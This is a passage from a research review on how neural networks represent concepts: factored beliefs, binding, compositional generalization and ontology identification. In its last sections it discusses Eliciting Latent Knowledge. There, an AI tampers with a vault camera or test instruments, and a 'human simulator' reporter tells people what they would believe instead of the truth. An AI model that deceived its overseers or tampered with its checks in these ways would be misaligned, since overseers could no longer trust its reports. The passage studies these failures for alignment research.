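Low energy could also have a simpler explanation. Each word in a walk follows one of its neighbours, so mixing each vector with the previous one would also bring neighbours together. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, provide better evidence by mixing walks from two graphs. The model represented both graphs at once in perpendicular subspaces, and pushing its vectors towards one graph moved its predictions in the intended direction. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

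Representations can also keep the old meaning alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the calendar circle remained in the two main dimensions and the new ring appeared in the next two.

### Is a rearranged map reusable?

The first tests suggested that models can hardly reuse such maps. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. The models' vectors reflected the grid, yet accuracy on this rule reached only about 40% on the smaller grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

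Even predicting the next word became difficult when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, although the map was just as clear. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which can write out their reasoning, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues call such representations *inert* because researchers can read them from the network, but the network can't use them for a new task.

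Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found a partial remedy in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and assignment of words to the grid. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested, even though the examples didn't reveal any word's position in the final grid.

The map was no clearer with examples in the prompt than without them, and the words kept roughly the same relative positions. But the map had moved into a nearly perpendicular subspace, so a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. Removing the map also damaged the predictions more when the prompt had examples, compared with removing a random subspace. The same map therefore seems to have moved to where later computations could use it.

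So a change in context can alter how the network stores items while preserving how they relate to each other. A map of these relations may support several predictions within one prompt, but a component that always reads the same direction can't use it in every prompt. This is a weaker kind of reuse than the list of features requires.

Ordinary text seems to cause milder changes. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven vectors together, without rotating the ring. Subtracting this common shift reduced the spread of each day's vectors from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius. The step from Monday to Tuesday is therefore nearly the same in different texts, so the same change to the vector can switch the day in each text. But the network has to account for the shift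 to read the day reliably in that plane.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Continuous weights can also produce behaviour that looks like a system of categories. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) propose that people rely on graded signals passing through a network whose connections change a little with each experience. An older theory in psychology held that people store categories in a hierarchy, with canary under bird and bird under animal. Rogers and McClelland build on David Rumelhart's network, which learns the properties of plants and animals. Like the children the psychologist Frank Keil studied, the network separates broad groups before finer ones, although no unit stands for "bird" in advance. Rogers and McClelland also use the model to explain why people with semantic dementia gradually lose such distinctions.

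Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained this order exactly in 2019 for a simplified network with two layers of weights, in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. If the weights start very small, learning splits into separate distinctions. The strength a of each distinction follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s measures how strongly the data support it. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then rapid, and it stops when a reaches s.

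A network can be trained on the properties of a canary, a robin, a rose and an oak. All four grow, the birds have wings, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as singing for the canary. For the distinction between birds and plants, s is √3, or about 1.73, and for the one between canary and robin it is 1. If both distinctions start at a strength of one millionth, the broad one is half learned at time 4.1 and the fine one at 6.9. When the network has learned 90% of the broad distinction, it has learned only about 1% of the fine one. At that point it gives both birds a score of nearly 0.5 for singing, much as a person might who knew about birds in general but not about canaries.

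Every weight changes smoothly throughout training, so a sudden improvement doesn't show that a network has acquired a discrete unit of skill. In this network each distinction is separable, because it has its own direction and grows independently of the others. Each distinction is also graded, so an animal with only some of a bird's properties would fall partway along that direction. But the network is linear, and the list of properties it learns from already divides the world into discrete facts.

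### Does a continuous system collapse into discrete regions?

The opposing view is that continuous dynamics settle into a few stable regions, which then act as discrete categories. Wyss (2025), in *How to Tame Your LLM*, presents a theorem to this effect. It describes a language model as a point that moves through a bounded continuous space as the model generates text. For any quantity f that depends on the point's position s, the *transfer operator* P gives its expected value one step later:

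(Pf)(s) = expected value of f after one step from s

Some patterns across the space keep their shape under P and only shrink by a factor λ at each step. Those with λ closest to 1 last longest. Wyss keeps the r longest-lasting patterns, divides the space according to which pattern is strongest at each point, and concludes that the model is functionally equivalent to a discrete symbolic system with r regions.

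A standard mathematical result is that if P is *compact*, which roughly means that finitely many patterns can approximate it as closely as one likes, then only finitely many values of λ exceed any given threshold. The problem is applying this result to language models.

For models that choose tokens at random, Wyss derives P's compactness by assuming that the next position has a smooth probability density. But a model with 50,000 tokens can move to at most 50,000 positions from any given one, so its next position has no such density. For models that always choose the likeliest token, P preserves the average squared size of every f over the long-run distribution, so P can be compact only if that distribution is confined to finitely many points. Assuming this is close to assuming the conclusion.

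The number of regions also depends on the assumption that there is a large gap between the r-th value of λ and the next. Compactness doesn't guarantee such a gap. If the values were 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, a threshold of 0.5 would keep 7 patterns and a threshold of 0.1 would keep 22, and there would be no reason to prefer either number.

Wyss next argues that each region has a finite logical description because the patterns are limits of functions that have one. Limits don't always inherit this property. For example, polynomials can approximate x·sin(1/x) as closely as one likes on the interval from 0 to 1, but that function crosses zero infinitely often. Wyss also claims, in a corollary, that the possible moves between regions never form a loop. This conflicts with the paper's assumption that the process keeps mixing over the whole space, since the moves of a process that returns to every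 region must form loops.

Wyss took sentences from six deliberately different domains, computed a vector for each sentence with a separate program, and built an artificial random process from the distances between the vectors. Three groups emerged, but they were only moderately stable when Wyss resampled the data, with an agreement score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because it generates no text.

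The steps around the weekday ring are better evidence for stable regions, but they concern one concept with only seven values. Other representations lose information if you keep only the region. For example, two nearby beliefs about Mess3 give different forecasts, and a difference of one character can decide whether a word fits on a line.

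## Separate subspaces for separate parts, and new combinations of them

The days of the week take up two dimensions of a network's activation space, and a count of characters takes up about six. A network that tracks several such quantities at once could give each its own dimensions or mix them together. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which arrangement next-token training produces. They reused two processes, Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, from the earlier work on belief states in transformers.

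### Two sizes for the same belief

Suppose two hidden switches operate independently, and a predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first being on and 0.3 to the second. It can store a probability for each combination: 0.24 for both on, 0.56 for only the first, 0.06 for only the second and 0.14 for neither. These add up to 1, so three numbers are enough. Or it can store just 0.8 and 0.3, and calculate the probability of any combination by multiplication.

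The first method is a *joint* representation and the second a *factored* one. If a belief about part n is a list of dₙ numbers, one of which follows from the others, the two methods need

joint dimensions = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1

factored dimensions = (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

A joint representation of five parts with three possible values each needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. For ten such parts, the figures are 59,048 and 20.

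But factoring can lose information, as it did for the predictor that stored "0 or 3" as probabilities of binary digits. If the two switches are always in the same state, storing a separate probability for each loses that fact.

Shai and colleagues give a condition under which factoring loses nothing. As before, a matrix T(x) updates the predictor's belief η when the token x arrives. The parts are *conditionally independent* if every such matrix is a tensor product of one matrix per part:

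T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of one list or matrix by every entry of the other. For the two switches, (0.8, 0.2) ⊗ (0.3, 0.7) gives the four probabilities above. Tensor products also obey the rule

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂)

So if the joint belief is a product before a token arrives, it is still a product afterwards, and the predictor can update its belief about each part separately. The theorem is that a linear map turns any such product into a list of the separate beliefs. This loses no information, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives back the joint one.

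The parts may still affect each other. For example, what one part emits can change how another behaves, as long as that emission can be determined from the token.

### Five parts behind 433 tokens

The training data came from three copies of Mess3, each emitting one of three letters at every step, and two copies of the Bloch Walk, each emitting one of four. Each combination of five letters had its own token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. Token 347, for instance, stood for the letters 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, but the network received only an arbitrary symbol and no information that there were five parts.

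The main transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance of its vectors. After training, 11 dimensions did. The factored theory predicts 10. The joint theory predicts 135 rather than 242, the full number of dimensions, because joint beliefs vary very little in many of them. A stream of 120 numbers is too small for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 numbers, which had enough room for it, also factored their beliefs. Linear regression recovered all five beliefs, including the fractals of Mess3 and the discs of the Bloch Walk.

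Shai and colleagues tested whether the parts had separate dimensions by varying the letters of one part, keeping the other four fixed, and measuring the directions in which the network's activations varied. The five parts took up 14 dimensions when counted one by one and 12 when pooled, so their subspaces overlapped only slightly. The separation began in the first step, where the network looks up a vector for each token. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, which is the number needed to represent each set of three letters in two dimensions and each set of four in three.

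A transformer might learn this arrangement because its last layer exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. When the parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five letter probabilities, so its score can be a sum of five letter scores, each computed from its own subspace. Like the earlier test on Mess3 alone, this experiment can't show whether the network tracks beliefs or stores only forecasts of the next letter.

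In a second experiment, the parts formed a chain in which letters from earlier parts changed how later parts behaved. This made the parts only conditionally independent. The network again used about 10 dimensions.

### Factoring that costs accuracy

In the third experiment, each token had probability ε of being replaced by a random one. This noise links the parts in the predictor's belief, so factoring the belief loses information. Suppose a token reports two hidden bits, each a fair coin toss, and half the time a random report replaces the true one. After the report "on, on", each bit is on with probability 0.75. But the second bit is on with probability 0.83 if the first is on, and only 0.5 if the first is off, because the report must then have been random. A factored belief stores only the 0.75 for each bit, so it loses this dependence between them.

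Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels (ε) between 0 and 0.5. At every level, the networks' representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although representations with more dimensions would have predicted better. They stayed near ten dimensions when the noise was 5% or less. At higher levels, they slowly spread into more dimensions as the networks' predictions improved, but they still resembled the factored representation more than the joint one.

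They conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. But the early collapse could also have happened because gradient descent tends to learn strong regularities before weak ones, as it did with birds and canaries. In these processes, each part alone supplies most of the useful information, and the links between parts add a little. The networks also passed through a stage with fewer than ten dimensions, which is as consistent with a general bias towards simple solutions as with a bias towards factoring. A better test would use a process whose parts predict almost nothing alone but a great deal together.

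Recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the effect. A plain recurrent network with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, one with 64 units used about 16, and LSTMs spread their vectors even more widely. All of them were still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

This is the best evidence so far that next-token training can produce separable parts. Each part has its own plane, and one can read that plane without knowing the others. Only the number of parts in the representation is discrete. The contents of each plane are continuous, and each plane is spread over many units.

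The processes are also synthetic, and the researchers built them from five parts. Nobody knows how many parts ordinary text has, or whether they are close to conditionally independent. Shai and colleagues expect large language models to be under even more pressure to factor, since the saving grows exponentially with the number of parts. That is plausible, but training doesn't always separate parts that could be separated, as the skull-drawing network of Kumar and colleagues shows. One difference is that the skull network had a single image to reproduce, while the five parts appeared in ever-changing combinations. There are about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens, far too many to learn one at a time.

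### Thoughts made of the same parts

The need to handle new combinations is an old argument for separate concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used it against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units explain thought. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In general, whoever can think aRb can think bRa. They call this *systematicity*.
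2. It is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents something, which connectionists accept.
4. The only good explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means the same in both.
5. Mental representations therefore have reusable parts.

The first premise is clearest by contrast with someone who learns English from a huge phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn also bet that animals are systematic, so no animal could pick out a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square.

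The last part of step 4 matters because some connectionists thought a concept might change slightly with context. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an example. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Similar meanings aren't enough, unless someone can say what kind of similarity would preserve the inference.

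They have another objection to networks with one feature for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved". Such a network can represent both thoughts, but the two features are as unrelated as any other pair, so if a network has one, that is no reason to expect it to have the other.

Step 4 is the weakest, because it relies on the lack of a better explanation. A network that had seen enough sentences of both kinds could learn them separately and behave just like a systematic one. They would then object that the network is systematic only by luck, whereas people are systematic by design. For an efficient predictor, the argument from limited resources helps to support step 4, since learning every sentence separately would take too much memory.

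If the argument works, it shows that the same parts are reused in different combinations. Reuse doesn't require discrete values, since "slower than" compares two continuous speeds. It also doesn't require each concept to have its own unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn say it makes little difference to them whether a network uses single units or patterns over many units.

### Binding a filler to a role

A network that only adds the vectors for John and the girl can't record who loves whom. If John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) either way. Smolensky (1990) solved this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by giving each role a vector too. The network takes the tensor product of each role with its filler, the thing that plays the role, and adds up the results.

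Suppose the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number of the filler by each number of the role gives four products:

| | 1st × 1st | 1st × 2nd | 2nd × 1st | 2nd × 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| The girl as loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum: John loves the girl | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| For comparison: the girl loves John | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

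To find out who the lover is, the network multiplies the sum by the role vector for the lover, taking the four numbers in pairs:

(3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2)

The answer is John. Using the role vector for the loved gives (3, 1), which is the vector for the girl. Applying the same two steps to the last row gives the girl as the lover and John as the loved.

The girl's contribution to the first calculation is zero because the two role vectors are perpendicular. *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* notes that exact recovery is also possible if the roles are only linearly independent, though the network then has to learn its readout differently.

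If the roles are perpendicular, each has its own subspace, so this is a factored representation. Every subspace also uses the same code for John, which factoring alone doesn't guarantee. Changing the role vector turns "John as lover" into "John as loved", so the two are no longer unrelated features. The five parts in the experiment with 433 tokens had separate subspaces, but nothing required them to share a code. A network could therefore pass that test without being systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

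The drawback is size. With fillers of 1,000 numbers and ten perpendicular roles, a structure takes 10,000 numbers, and placing it inside one role of a larger sentence takes 100,000. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of later schemes, usually compress each binding back to a fixed length, which adds some noise.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, use these schemes and the success of language models to argue that vectors can do everything psychologists expect of concepts. Distances between vectors explain why people are quicker to recognise typical members of a category. Bindings represent relations, and a vector gets its meaning from the part it plays in a computation. They compare this to a computer that stores the fraction a/b as a pair of whole numbers, (a, b), and adds fractions by the rule

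(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

Nothing about the pair makes a the numerator except how the rule treats it.

Piantadosi and colleagues present their view as a way to unify symbols and vectors, not as an alternative to symbols. That makes it easier to accept but less informative. If vectors can imitate any symbolic system, we can't tell whether concepts are separable or reusable just from knowing that they are vectors.

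Philosophers have made a similar objection to replies like Smolensky's. *Systematicity redux* puts it as a dilemma: either a network fails to explain systematicity, or it explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so is no alternative to one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes a long dispute over whether any of the early models escaped this dilemma. The dilemma matters a good deal for whether connectionism is a distinct theory of the mind, but less for what efficient prediction requires, because in the second case the reusable parts exist and a distributed code stores them.

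### Does scale bring new combinations?

A network that could use a binding scheme may not learn one in training. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks on simple commands. The networks learned "jump" only on its own, but they learned "walk", "walk twice" and many other commands with other verbs. They almost always failed when given "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It combined new words about as well as people did, but still failed on commands that required longer outputs than any in its training.

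Studies published between these two tested whether more data or larger models alone would help. *-CFQ* (2020) used the translation of questions into database queries and found that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a similar study in which larger language models were better at getting the form of the output right but more prone to some kinds of overfitting.

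More recent experiments vary the number of examples and the variety of combinations separately. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. With three values of each property and two-thirds of the combinations in the training set, the networks were nearly perfect on those combinations, but accuracy on the rest fell by 27% to 95%. In a harder version with only a third of the combinations, accuracy on the rest still fell by 60% to 80% with four times as many images. Adding more values or combinations worked much better than adding images.

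*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Each task was a small function built by adding up a few modules from a fixed set. Choosing 3 modules out of 16, for example, gives 560 combinations. Ordinary feedforward networks learned to perform combinations they had never trained on, and they improved as the networks got larger and trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

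The two results are compatible, because here more data meant more combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found that scale didn't help if a module was missing from the training tasks, or if one group of modules never appeared with the others. In the second case, several sets of modules fit the training data equally well, so no method could choose the right one. Rare modules also caused errors, but a few very common ones did no harm.

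They used artificial tasks to control which combinations the networks saw. They cite many studies, all from 2025 or earlier, in which larger models still did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. Nobody has a list of the parts in real data, so it is hard to tell whether such a model can't combine them or hasn't seen enough combinations.

### Linear parts and success

Both groups looked for the parts inside their networks. Redhardt and colleagues fitted linear probes to identify the modules in a task. When training succeeded, the probes worked well (R² of at least 0.90), even when the input described the task only by examples. A linear probe could recover nothing from the examples themselves. Across network sizes and kinds of input, probe accuracy correlated closely with how well the network handled new combinations of modules.

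When the input listed the modules, networks that failed on new combinations had lost this information by their deeper layers. Supplying a network with separate concepts is therefore not enough to make it use them. The relationship between the readability of the parts and success was looser in four image generators given prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes". There, readability accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success across types of prompt.

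Uselis and colleagues found that being able to read each property from a network's vectors is not sufficient for the network to handle new combinations either. When the network was trained on about a quarter of the combinations, a probe trained on all of them could identify each property perfectly, but the network still made many errors on new ones. When it was trained on more than three-quarters, the vectors became nearly additive. The vector for a red square was close to a "red" vector plus a "square" vector, color vectors were nearly perpendicular to shape vectors, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% for most of the datasets.

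If the vectors are exactly additive, a few combinations determine all the others. For example,

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations can be enough to work out the rest, with each colour and each shape appearing twice. The 20 have to form a connected chain. If half of the colours appeared only with half of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, there would be no way to work out the combinations of a colour from one group with a shape from the other. Redhardt and colleagues found the same need for connection in modules.

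Additive vectors are therefore sufficient for new combinations. The same three researchers later argued that they are also necessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider a fixed network with a linear readout for each of k yes-or-no concepts, trained by gradient descent on log loss. They require three things:

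- The readout can represent every combination.
- Training on any permitted set of combinations gives correct answers on all of them.
- Every permitted set gives exactly the same probabilities.

For k two-valued concepts, a permitted set can have as few as k + 1 combinations, such as 11 out of 1,024 for ten concepts. The vectors must then be sums of one part per concept, and the direction that changes one concept must be perpendicular to the direction that changes any other.

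Gradient descent gradually turns the weights for "red" towards the boundary with the widest margin. Under the third requirement, those weights end up pointing along the difference between red and not red. Changing a square into a circle must leave the score for "red" unchanged, so that change has to be perpendicular to the weights, and therefore to the difference between red and not red.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third requirement, which no real network meets exactly. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. In pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of parts explained only 40% to 60% of the concept-relevant variance, compared with 12% to 42% for random baselines. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose vectors were closer to sums of parts did better on new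 combinations. Better training could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no concepts, as the proof by Jiang and colleagues does, so it can't show that concepts must be discrete. A related result, which also covers continuous properties, is that a network needs at least k dimensions for linear readouts to identify k concepts in every combination. This is compatible with superposition because superposition relies on few features being active at once, while the limit applies when every combination has to be possible. In the image models, continuous properties such as position usually needed no more than four dimensions each, and often no more than two, while discrete ones such as shape took more.

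These image experiments also test something simpler than the thoughts about John and the girl. Uselis and colleagues describe a network that has often seen a cat on a person and must recognise a person on a cat. Their theory requires the network to detect a person and a cat in both pictures, and a sum of two vectors is enough for that. The sum doesn't show which is on top, and they acknowledge that their list of concepts leaves out such relations. To tell the two pictures apart, a network also needs some form of binding.

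## What each answer implies for ontology identification

A network can recombine its parts correctly even when people can't tell which part, if any, corresponds to something a person would name. An *ontology* is the set of things and categories a model uses to describe the world, and *ontology identification* means finding what in an AI's ontology corresponds to a given human concept. This matters most when people want to give an AI a goal, because they state goals in their own concepts.

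The standard example is an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond in *Diamond maximizer* (2015) because it seems to have an exact definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the AI's model treats every atom as a basic object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon. They can then write a goal that counts type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours. If the AI later discovers nuclear physics and switches to a model with protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, the goal will have nothing to count.

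A person would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Nobody has a general formula for this step, according to Arbital. Forbidding the AI to change its ontology doesn't help. If it may consider only universes of classical atoms, the simplest one that fits quantum experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the AI's camera shows. The AI would then try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer.

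New physics is the most dramatic cause of the problem, but according to Arbital, an AI will probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it revises the laws of nature. Each new representation can break the goal in the same way new physics can.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such a change an ontological crisis and gives a method for very small models. Let U(r) be the value of each state r in the old model, and let φ(r, s) be the probability that state s of the new model translates to r. Then

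new value of s = Σ φ(r, s) · U(r), summed over all old states r

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. A program searched for a translation φ between the two models, and a reverse translation, that would let each model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, taking a step there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the step directly. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will see.

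The best result from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would hope. But if the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same φ would give the middle position a value of about 0.5, and we can't tell from the structure of the two models whether that is right.

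De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs a list of the states in both models, which nobody has for a large neural network or a person.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why we can't avoid translation by defining goals in terms of what people see. Most of what people value depends on latent variables in their models of the world. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. An AI that merely convinced them of it wouldn't give them what they want. The pointers problem is to determine which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means.

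### Diamond in four predictors

How hard the translation is depends on how the AI stores the relevant information. Suppose it has a separate variable for diamond, as the strongest claims about efficient prediction would suggest. Arbital's example is "Category #803,844" in a list. If there are a million yes-or-no variables and each wrong one matches a label half the time, 20 labelled examples leave about one wrong candidate, and 30 almost certainly leave none. A program could also search for the right structure, such as things bonded to four others of the same kind, and repeat the search whenever the model changes.

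The weakness of this calculation is that a wrong variable can match the labels for reasons other than chance. The AI may also have a variable for whether a person would think something is a diamond. If people supply the labels, that variable matches all of them, however many there are.

Another predictor might determine whether there is a diamond without storing the answer in one place. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a model that records what is at each point in space. A person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", and a program can work out which by checking every point. For a vault 3 metres on each side, with points 1 centimetre apart, that takes 27 million checks. The theorem about natural latents can guarantee that a translation exists, but not that it is fast.

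A code spread over many units can still be simple to translate if a linear probe can decode it. Translation is harder when it needs a long computation, or when a human concept matches a small group of variables instead of one, as can happen with two good descriptions of a random walk. A longer translation also has more ways to be right on every example and wrong elsewhere, so it needs more checking.

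A third predictor might use a continuous quantity where people use separate categories. Carbon coatings vary in the share of their atoms that have four carbon neighbours, and a model could use this share to predict hardness without separating diamond from other carbon. Someone then has to choose the share at which carbon counts as diamond. Gemstones and pencil leads are classified the same way whether the boundary is 20% or 80%, so these examples can't settle the choice. But the choice matters for an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, because it won't keep to familiar materials. If the boundary is at 80%, and material just above it costs a tenth as much as pure diamond, the AI will make ten times as much of the cheaper material and no gemstones.

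Discrete variables don't remove this difficulty. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and abilities, we have to decide how much we care about an animal that has some of them. The answer depends on what people value, so we couldn't find it even if we understood the predictor perfectly.

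Finally, a predictor may have no counterpart for the concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. If a model handled diamonds similarly, we would have to rebuild the concept from its predictions. We could ask the model to predict what a scratch test or an X-ray machine would show, and count whatever would pass as diamond. This works only while the instruments are reliable, and an AI trying to pass the tests could tamper with the instruments.

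Some concepts lack a counterpart because they don't refer to anything. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A more accurate predictor is less likely to contain such a concept, and the AI would need some other way to decide what to do for that person.

### Why accurate prediction does not select the right translator

Christiano and colleagues use the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault to illustrate the main difficulty. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan could look good because it interferes with the camera, so the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

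At least two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* computes what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, and the *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera's picture | No | Yes |

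The training set can include clumsy tampering that people notice, but not tampering that fools the people who label it. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore have the same training error. Improving the predictor doesn't help choose between them, because both read the same predictor and neither affects its forecasts. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 examples, it can match all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator can match only 995.

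One way to discourage the human simulator is to penalise complexity, since it has to contain a model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the direct translator may grow with the predictor. If the predictor has a separate variable for diamond, the translator only has to look it up, so it is much simpler than the simulator. If an answer depends on a large share of 10¹³ variables, the translator can be more complex than the simulator. How a predictor stores its concepts therefore affects which reporter training is likely to find, but not which one is honest.

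Christiano and colleagues find penalising computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. They don't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make it the faster reporter. A related idea is to reward reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's computation, before it has computed what the camera will show. This fails if a thief first tampers with the camera. The predictor may then compute that people won't notice anything, and only later compute whether the theft will succeed, so a reporter can save time by answering "yes" after the first step.

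The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state. A human simulator can also pass this test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among beliefs a person might hold.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples show only that each method can fail. A commenter on the Arbital article thinks the problem of changing physics is less serious, arguing that whatever process first taught the AI a concept could also find it in a new model. That is a good reply to the story about nuclear physics, but it works only if the process originally found the right concept.

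### Are networks converging on one representation?

If all capable predictors ended up with similar concepts, we would have more reason to expect an AI to have ours. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one.

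They took captioned images from Wikipedia and, for each one, found the most similar images according to a vision model and the most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common. With 1,024 images and lists of ten, chance would give a score of about 0.01. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

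The agreement is still low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, which means their lists of ten shared 1.35 items on average. When the lists came from 15 million images, the score fell to 0.008. The paper also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models.

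Part of the fall comes from the measure, because the ten closest images are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 but a far smaller share of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% at every size, the score stayed stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, also attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so scale doesn't explain the whole fall. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad similarities but not on fine ones.

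Other measures support this. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities between inputs and depends mostly on the broadest patterns. On photographs with detailed captions, the CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between two vision models. For a measure that compares the full ranking of distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the gap.

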